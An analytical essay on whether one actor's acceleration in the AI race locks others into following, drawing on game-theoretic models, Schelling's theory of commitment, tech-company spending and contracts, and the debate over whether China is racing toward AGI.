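# Lock-in of technology races: when early acceleration forces others to follow, and when they can decline

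## The claim that one actor's acceleration forces the rest to follow

A technology race is a contest in which each participant's reward depends on reaching some capability before the others or staying ahead of them. The most familiar example is the nuclear arms race of the Cold War, and companies and governments now argue about the race to build advanced artificial intelligence. A common argument is that once some participants commit to going faster, the rest must match their pace or accept a subordinate position, so the race continues even if most participants would prefer a slower one.

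Two of those people made a version of this argument at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run the leading AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. Amodei thought it might be one or two years away, Hassabis five to ten. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis suggested that "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast might be good for society, though it would take coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei replied that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard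 to get. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be just "between me and Demis", and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

Hassabis was more explicit in another Davos interview, quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing. He said "I think so", but added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. Proposals to slow down multiplied over the following months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that by 12 September the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace.

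### Racing, declining and lock-in

Acceleration means developing faster than one would if no rival existed, usually by giving up some safety. A company that would have trained its next model on the same day without rivals is not accelerating, however fast it is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly says that an actor races when the wish to get there before others is the main reason for its decisions about AI development. Declining means choosing not to match a rival's acceleration, whether by slowing down, pausing, following at a distance or leaving the contest.

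Race lock-in is a state in which no actor gains by slowing down alone, although all or most would prefer that everyone slowed. Hassabis was describing it when he called a one-sided pause useless. The economists Brian Arthur and Paul David used "lock-in" to mean the survival of an inferior technical standard, such as David's example of the QWERTY keyboard, because so many people have already adopted it. Writers on the long-term future use the word to mean the permanent fixing of a society's values or institutions. Race lock-in concerns only the pace of development and lasts only as long as the incentives behind it.

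The AI race involves several kinds of actors. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for customers, investors and staff. Most of these companies are in the United States, whose government can speed them up or hold them back. China has its own developers, such as DeepSeek, and Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that Hassabis put China's technology just months behind America's. Most other states have no frontier developer. They can try to build one, buy access to someone else's systems, or press the leaders to slow down, and they would suffer from a global disaster as much as anyone.

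*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), notes that states, firms and researchers are running several races at once, each with its own incentives. A company that reaches an agreement with its domestic rivals may therefore still feel unable to slow down because of a foreign competitor, which was Amodei's position at Davos.

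### Two games

The argument's structure comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. An actor's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every actor is playing a best reply to the others, so none can do better by changing course alone, even if the result is bad for all of them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing. They use the following numbers to show how its advocates see the AI race between two actors, A and B. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

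| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, so does B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Albert Tucker named it after a story about two suspects questioned separately, in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed each other.

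A danger that racing creates for everyone can change an actor's best choice. Suppose the risk of a shared disaster lowers both actors' payoffs by 1.5 whenever at least one of them races. Abraham and colleagues model risk this way, reducing both countries' payoffs by the same amount if either one accelerates. Racing alone is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so restraint is now the best reply to restraint. But if B races, A gets minus 1.5 by holding back and 0.5 by racing, so racing is still the best reply to racing. There are now two equilibria, one in which both race and a better one in which neither does.

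Game theorists call a race a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, when each actor would rather hold back as long as the others do. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. Actors in a stag hunt have no reason to race once each is confident that the others will hold back. That assurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where an actor does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Which game the actors are in depends on how the shared risk compares with the first-mover advantage, which is the difference in value between getting the technology first and getting it second. Formal race models derive the threshold between the two games.

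Journalists and commentators usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. When more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international means of slowing development, Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called their predicament a classic example. The preferences that Hassabis and Amodei voiced at Davos fit a stag hunt better. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing if everyone else stopped, but Hassabis said he would favour stopping. Anthropic took a similar position in a June statement, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, makes the general case for reading the race this way. However, as Nonzero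 remarks, Hassabis's answer is easy to give when no one expects the other players to agree, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do if the others really stopped.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in steps, the argument for following an accelerating rival has five premises.

1. Some actor has committed to accelerate and will not turn back.
2. Others can see this and could keep up.
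3. Coming second is much worse than sharing the lead.
4. Joining the race adds little to a danger that already exists.
5. No agreement, guarantee or threat can change the first four in time.

The conclusion is that each remaining actor must match the pace or accept a subordinate position.

Premise 1 treats the rival's choice as fixed. A commitment here is a step, visible to others, that makes it impossible for an actor to slow down later or leaves it worse off if it does. If B has committed to racing, only the right-hand column of the table matters, and there A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. The argument therefore doesn't require a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is also the best reply to racing in the coordination game. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the premise bluntly in September 2026, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*: "We can't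 pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Premise 2 is needed because an actor must know about the acceleration before it can respond, and must be close enough for a response to be worth making. Amodei's "similar pace" and Hassabis's gap of a few months both imply that the leading American and Chinese developers are within reach of each other. A small country with no AI industry may know about the acceleration but have no means of keeping up, in which case only the second half of the conclusion, the subordinate position, applies to it.

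People who make the argument usually write most about premise 3. Anthropic made the commercial version in a document it showed investors in 2023, which Nonzero quotes. It wrote that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Between states, the fear is military, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace it to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder take control over everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of the coming decade in AI was reportedly read in US policy circles, wrote that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind for good.

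*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash alongside Aschenbrenner. Ash argues that a trailing country could not catch up later. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and its ability to fire back deters an attack. But Ash holds that building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that had held back would have no means of retaliating once its rival succeeded, and no time to build one.

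Premise 3 compares falling behind with sharing the lead, not with winning outright. An actor that expects at best to draw level still has a reason to match a rival's acceleration, provided that being level is much better than being behind.

Premise 4 answers the worry that racing is dangerous. It rests on a distinction between the shared risk, the danger of a disaster that would harm every actor whoever caused it, and the added risk, the increase in that danger when one more actor joins. In the worked example above, A lost the 1.5 whether it joined B's race or stayed out, so that loss did not affect its choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum state the same reasoning as an objection to their own view: if an opponent is racing anyway, most of the danger exists whatever one does, and joining raises it slightly while substantially reducing the chance that the opponent ends up dominant. Someone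 can therefore believe that the race might end in catastrophe and consistently conclude that they should join it.

Leaders may also give more weight to the danger of falling behind than to the danger of racing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, describes how leaders may speed up further to avoid losing sovereignty or market position if they see that loss as certain and immediate, and a disaster from the race as only possible and distant.

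The remaining premise, premise 5, is that actors cannot change their incentives in time. They can try to do so with an agreement to slow down together, a guarantee that the winner will not abuse its position, or a threat to punish whoever accelerates. *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives several reasons to expect agreements on AI to fail. No authority above states can enforce them. Developers can copy software and train models in secret, which makes compliance hard to verify. Each party also has a strong incentive to cheat once the others have restrained themselves. Aschenbrenner thought that in a tight race any arms-control arrangement would be "extremely unstable", because breaking out of it would be too easy. Even a workable agreement could come too late, since a system of inspections that takes ten years to negotiate would not help a government that expects the race to be over in three.

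The conclusion that other actors "must" follow is a claim about their self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's interests from the claim that the nation morally ought to race, which would also need the assumption that its victory is much better for the world. The argument also doesn't rule out accepting second place. A company might live with a smaller share of the market, and a state might live with dependence on a foreign supplier more easily than with foreign domination, so the strength of an actor's reason to follow depends on how bad second place is for it.

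If the premises hold, one determined actor is enough to start the race. Suppose one country commits and a second follows because it fears being left behind. A third country might have tolerated one rival ahead of it, but now it faces two. Abraham and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which each decision to accelerate pressures the others to do the same. Once every actor that can keep up has joined, none of them gains by slowing down alone, and the race is locked in, even though all but the first may not have wanted to race.

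## What counts as a commitment to accelerate, and who has made one

Even if one determined actor is enough to start a race, at least one must exist for the argument to hold. Under premise 1, that actor must have taken a step toward faster development that it could not reverse without losses, and its rivals must know about it. By late 2026 the largest American technology companies had come closest, with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars each. But those contracts oblige them to pay for computing capacity and let them choose what to run on it. The US government has declared a race but can still change course, and scholars disagree about whether China is racing toward AGI.

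### Schelling's account of commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some freedom of choice. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. A promise never to go higher would not convince the seller, who knows that the buyer would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

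The bet works because it changes what the buyer will want to do later, and because the seller can see this change. A secret bet would reduce the buyer's flexibility and gain nothing. A commitment to accelerate needs the same two features.

Announcements, plans and habits are often mistaken for commitments. A company whose chief executive announces that it will build AGI first still has all its options, though it would face some embarrassment if it didn't. A plan is a better guide to what a company will do, but the company can revise it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported in February on the capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October the same four companies were forecasting $720–740 billion,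 even though Microsoft had just cut its own figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late. A company that has raised its spending every quarter for years will probably do so again, but the habit imposes no penalty for stopping.

Schelling warned that contracts bind less tightly than they seem. In his example, a house buyer commits to a maximum price by betting a third party that he won't pay more, but the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release him from the bet. Because whoever is owed a contractual penalty can waive it, the penalty binds firmly only when the people who would all have to agree to the waiver are numerous or hard to reach.

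A commitment can also have opposite effects on different opponents. Schelling describes a driver who speeds up until he can't stop, so that the other driver, seeing this, has to yield. In the race argument, rivals who see such a step speed up too, because the payoffs are different. A collision is worse for the second driver than yielding, but in the prisoner's dilemma table A gets 2 by racing against a racer and 0 by holding back. An actor that commits in order to deter others may therefore lead them to race. Two actors can also commit at the same time. Schelling imagines bargainers who each sign a commitment by letter before the other's letter arrives, and end up bound to incompatible positions. Two governments that each commit to racing before learning of the other's decision would have the same problem.

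### Money spent and money promised

An AI developer could stop training more capable models and keep selling access to the ones it has. A step therefore commits the developer to acceleration only if it also makes that option worse.

Capital spending is the most visible of these steps. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Fortune (2026) noted in February that their spending had become concentrated on expanding computing power for AI. This spending makes the next step cheaper, because a company that already owns the chips needs only electricity, staff and machine time to train a new model. The money already spent is not itself a reason to continue, since it is gone whether or not the company trains another model.

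Google told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the quarter went on servers and network equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and forty. Owners therefore have good reason to keep their equipment busy, but they can do that by running existing models. Meta told investors that its Muse model was "very compute-intensive to run". The money already spent makes faster development cheaper, but it gives owners a stronger reason to use what they have built than to speed up development. Fitzgerald also counts mentions of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in each company's results, and found none for Amazon or Google.

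Contracts for future supplies are a stronger commitment, because the buyer still owes the money if it changes its mind. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the following figures from company filings for 30 September 2026.

| Company | Contracted purchases | Leases not yet begun | What the purchase figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | $130.5 billion | Includes open purchase orders, and takes the contractual maximum where price or volume can vary in multi-year deals |
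| Meta | $454.5 billion | $355.7 billion | Non-cancelable contracts, with variable deals at their minimum |
| Amazon | $159.6 billion for property and equipment; $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software | $164.9 billion | Leaves out ordinary orders that Amazon can generally cancel, and takes variable deals at their minimum |

These totals shouldn't be added together because the companies count differently, and Microsoft publishes no comparable total. The *Wall Street Journal* attempted a broader sum in August, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026). It found about $3 trillion of such obligations at nine companies, roughly five times their capital spending over the previous year.

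Some of these contracts closely resemble Schelling's bet. Alphabet's energy agreements, which run as late as 2054, generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power whether or not it takes it, and to pay a substantial fee if it ends the deal early. Meta has agreed to lease Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana, for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to twenty. If it leaves before twenty years, it must cover the losses of the project's bondholders.

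Even so, these are obligations to pay for buildings, electricity and machines, all of which can run old models as well as train new ones. Rivals can read the totals every quarter, but the filings seldom show what a company is buying, let alone how it will use the capacity. The contracts also cover only part of the companies' plans. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and "meaningfully more" in 2027, yet its binding agreements to buy property and equipment in 2027 come to $63.9 billion, less than a third of the 2026 figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless there is serious "pacing" of the AI market.

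Schelling's point about renegotiation also applies. Meta has up to $14.7 billion of cloud-computing obligations that shrink if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. A company that slowed down alone would probably find takers for its unwanted capacity, perhaps among rivals that were still expanding. If they all cut back together, each would be trying to shed capacity that few others wanted. Long-term contracts may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than to a lone one.

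Investors and lenders add a less direct pressure. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion for the twelve months to September. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Companies in that position need their new capacity to earn money soon. If customers leave any developer whose models fall behind, selling access to old models may not bring in enough, which gives the companies a financial reason to train new ones. Customers do seem to switch quickly. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 usage data from the coding tool Cursor, in which the top model changed nearly every month.

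But this pressure lasts only while rivals keep improving their models, because customers would have nothing better to switch to if every developer stopped. Debts and contracts therefore give a company a strong reason to keep up with the others, but Premise 1 requires an actor that will keep accelerating whatever the others do.

### Staff, suppliers, doctrine and reputation

Suppliers have a large stake in the spending. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion of future revenue that the major cloud providers have under contract, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is also a major investor in the companies that use them. It has backed nearly a third of the AI start-ups founded since 2023 that are worth over $1 billion, according to PitchBook figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing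 Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*. A slowdown at OpenAI or Anthropic would hurt these suppliers, which could press them to continue. Still, a supplier earns the same whether a chip is used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

Research staff tie a company to development more closely than data centres do. Managers can switch a data centre overnight from training models to running them, but they can't so quickly reassign a team of researchers whose skill is building new models, and the team may leave for a rival if it has nothing new to build. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) described industry research groups competing for a limited pool of talented people. But staff can also push for slower development, as the 1,200 employees who petitioned for a slowdown in July 2026 did, and a company can move researchers to safety work.

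Governments come closest to a commitment in official doctrine. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", which describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes that passage. It also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into various military systems, arguing that "speed wins".

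This is a weak commitment by Schelling's standard. He observed that when a law limits what an executive can concede, and the legislature clearly won't meet in time to change it, the executive's position is firm and the other side knows it. An executive free to set its own terms lacks that firmness. The Action Plan is the executive's own document, and a president can withdraw it as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI safety reporting soon after taking office. In 2024, a commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI that would have tied the government more firmly to development, but the commission could only advise Congress.

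The belief that America must beat China has outlasted any one policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators of both parties on the need to win, along with Biden's farewell address. But the Biden and Trump administrations drew opposite conclusions from this belief. Biden's restricted China's access to advanced chips, while Trump's loosened the controls and allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

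This is partly because officials disagree about what winning means. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A country can win in that sense by exporting what it has already built. Hegseth's order was also about putting existing AI to use, in this case in the armed forces. For companies developing new models, the doctrine mainly removes rules that might slow them down, which permits them to accelerate but doesn't oblige them to.

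Leaders can also stake their reputations on going faster. Schelling pointed out that this requires publicity, since an audience has to see both the promise and any retreat from it. Trump has publicized his position heavily. Rendall and colleagues quote his declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which the *New York Times* reported in September 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has told investors that the company can fund its expansion, and he would have to explain to them why if it stopped expanding.

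But vague promises are easier to escape. Schelling noted that a negotiator who wants to back down looks for a new interpretation of the commitment. "Winning" can be interpreted in many ways, including some compatible with slower development. Jassy's promise is about capacity and growth, so Amazon could keep it without training a more powerful model. Several AI chiefs have also staked some of their reputation on the opposite course by endorsing a slower pace in 2026.

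### Whether China is racing to AGI

American officials usually name China as the rival that won't stop, so their version of premise 1 depends on what China is doing. Some evidence suggests that China is racing. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said they aim to build AGI. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government said it intends to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

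Chinese companies are also close behind. Asia Society describes models released around Lunar New Year that came within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, with little sign of an arms-control agreement between the two countries.

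Transformer's account of the opposite view draws on Chinese policy documents and interviews with specialists. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies whose value came from wide use. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI.

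Chinese developers also spend far less. Zhipu raised around $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that scaling up language models will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao argue that AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world.

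Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper with Cave, went further in a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He called the story of a US–China race for global dominance a fiction in significant respects, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and China doesn't frame AI development that way. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies. Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

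These sources are not independent. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues cite both his work and that joint paper. The sources also rely heavily on what China does publicly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars must infer its intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules. A secret programme would leave few traces in a document like the AI+ Initiative, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China talks and behaves "in public".

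The spending gap is also hard to interpret. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make little sense for them. That reason holds only while chips and money are short, so these laboratories might accelerate if the loosening of American export controls lets them buy more chips.

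On the public evidence, several Chinese companies want to build AGI and are following the American ones closely, but the Chinese state has taken no visible step that would leave it worse off if it slowed down. Bessent is predicting a choice when he says the Chinese won't pause. He may be right, but China might still slow down if the United States did, whereas a real commitment would rule that out.

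### The argument that there is no race

Arbel and Tokson reject the premise for a different reason. They argue that the competition between the United States and China is not a race, whatever either government believes, because AI has no finish line like the Moon landing that ended the space race. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it into lasting submission.

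Knowledge in AI also leaks, so when a leader speeds up, its competitors tend to speed up too. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about its methods. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Competitors can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

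Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept a lead for decades in some fields, such as stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute those leads to industrial capacity, enormous capital investment and manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down. Advances in AI, they say, spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. They also doubt that a lead compounded by self-improving AI would last, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck.

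Most of this counts against premise 3, the claim that coming second is much worse than sharing the lead. It counts less against premise 1, because a contest without a finish line can still reward whoever is ahead for as long as they stay there, and Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having. Also, if a government binds itself to race because it believes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world, its rivals have to deal with that commitment even if the belief is false.

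### How talk of a race can start one

An actor chooses its best reply to what it thinks its rivals will do, so a false report that a rival has committed to accelerate has the same effect as a true one, at least until someone discovers the mistake. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. The United States has also raced against rivals who turned out not to be racing, notably during the Cold War.

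In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning that the narrative of a race can create risk, as can an actual race. One danger they identify is an incentive to cut corners. They treat the narrative as more than talk, since they also describe real changes in strategy, including China's announcement that it aimed for global leadership.

Arbel and Tokson explain how talk of a race could start one. Each country sees the other's extra investment as a sign of aggressive intent and invests more in response, and each round then serves as new evidence that the race is real. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another and leave both less secure. Rendall and colleagues apply this reasoning to China, which they think may feel compelled to start racing if the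 narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

Some people who spread the narrative gain from it. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". His company, Scale AI, had received a $249 million deal from the Department of Defense in 2022. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, saying the bill would let China take the lead. These financial interests make the statements poor evidence of what China has committed itself to. They don't make the claims false, and Rendall and colleagues allow that some of these people probably believe what they say.

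There is little direct evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese behaviour. The best example in Transformer's account comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan, and a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it describes a plausible way for rhetoric to weaken the people who might otherwise hold a country back. The rhetoric has not ended contact between the two governments. Transformer also cites a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that they were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

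## When matching a faster rival is the best reply

If a rival really has committed to going faster, whether to match it depends largely on premise 4, the claim that one more racer adds little to a danger that already exists. If a second racer adds no danger, the best reply is to race, however terrible the possible disaster. If it adds enough danger, the best reply is to decline, and even a small addition can be enough when a disaster would be far worse than finishing second.

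### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues built one of the simplest models of this choice. Two countries each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. The first country receives a payoff A, and the second receives a smaller payoff B from using the technology once its rival has built it. (A and B are now amounts, not the names of the players.)

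If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by one country or both causes each of them an expected harm c from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, a country's expected payoff (the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each is) is as follows.

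| What happens | Formula | Value | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.6 − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It holds back and its rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 4.4 − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 6 − c | 5 | 3 |

If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so those 20 percentage points are worth 1.6. In general, the gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B). But the country also loses c by accelerating, so it does better by accelerating only if the gain exceeds c.

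With c = 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 6.6 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 rather than 3.4 if the rival accelerates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. With c = 3, accelerating alone brings only 4.6, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back. This is a coordination game, in which the countries may both hold back and get 6 each or both accelerate and get 3 each.

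Raising c from 1 to 3 doesn't change a country's best reply to a rival that accelerates. The country gets 6 − c by matching and 4.4 − c by holding back, so matching is better by 1.6 whatever c is. Abraham and colleagues also find that, in their versions of the race that unfold over time, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

Some race models let countries only speed up or slow down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other's work. When the game is played once, both sides choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. A country that can damage its rival's programme can therefore respond to acceleration without matching it, though not peacefully.

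### How much danger a second racer adds

The cost c drops out of the comparison because Abraham and colleagues assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one. They note that the game would change without this simplification, but they don't work out how. To do so, we can add one term to their model, a further cost d that the second racer imposes on both countries. This is the added risk of premise 4.

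If both countries accelerate, each now gets 6 − c − d. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still gets 4.4 − c. The advantage of matching has shrunk from 1.6 to 1.6 − d, so declining is better once d exceeds 1.6. The size of c still doesn't affect this choice, because c is subtracted from both payoffs. It affects a country's choice only when the rival is holding back. Different combinations of c and d produce four different games.

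| | d below 1.6 | d above 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **c below 1.6** | Prisoner's dilemma: both race | Chicken: one races and the other declines |
| **c above 1.6** | Coordination game: both race or neither does | Neither races, since holding back is best whatever the rival does |

In chicken, the game that Schelling's two drivers play, the best reply is to do the opposite of one's rival, so if one country visibly commits to accelerating, the other does best to decline. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because, in their model, it requires, among other things, that holding back make a country more likely to come first. If racing also adds risk, chicken no longer requires that assumption, but the second country to race must add more danger than the first did. This could happen if a lone leader would take its time but a close contest would make both countries careless.

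Expected losses such as c and d combine the probability of a disaster with its severity. Suppose a disaster would reduce each country's payoff by 100, which is 12.5 times the gap between first and second place. Declining is then the better choice if a second racer would raise the probability of disaster by more than 1.6 percentage points. If a disaster would reduce each payoff by only 20, the threshold rises to 8 points. Two governments could therefore agree on how much a second racer would raise the probability of disaster and still disagree about whether to join, because one fears extinction and the other fears something more like a severe industrial accident.

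Nobody has measured the added risk for AI, which depends partly on what happens after someone wins. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the loser's own AI can do no harm, because the first superintelligence either defeats any later system or makes it safe. But in a reply to a reader, the author says that if a loser's AI with the wrong goals could also cause a catastrophe, mutual restraint would become the only equilibrium once the risk was high enough. This corresponds to the bottom right-hand box of the table.

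Competition can also make each racer more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to bring disaster when it arrives. Above a certain market size, the firms still keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

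### Pausing while a rival races

In the founding model of AI races, the added risk depends on who wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster by any team at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, teams regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

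Each team cuts safety until the added risk of a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. Suppose two teams have full enmity and capabilities that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. In the model, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, neither cuts safety at all. If the two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Teams that know only their own capability cut safety more when they are weak, and teams that know everyone's cut it more when they are closely matched.

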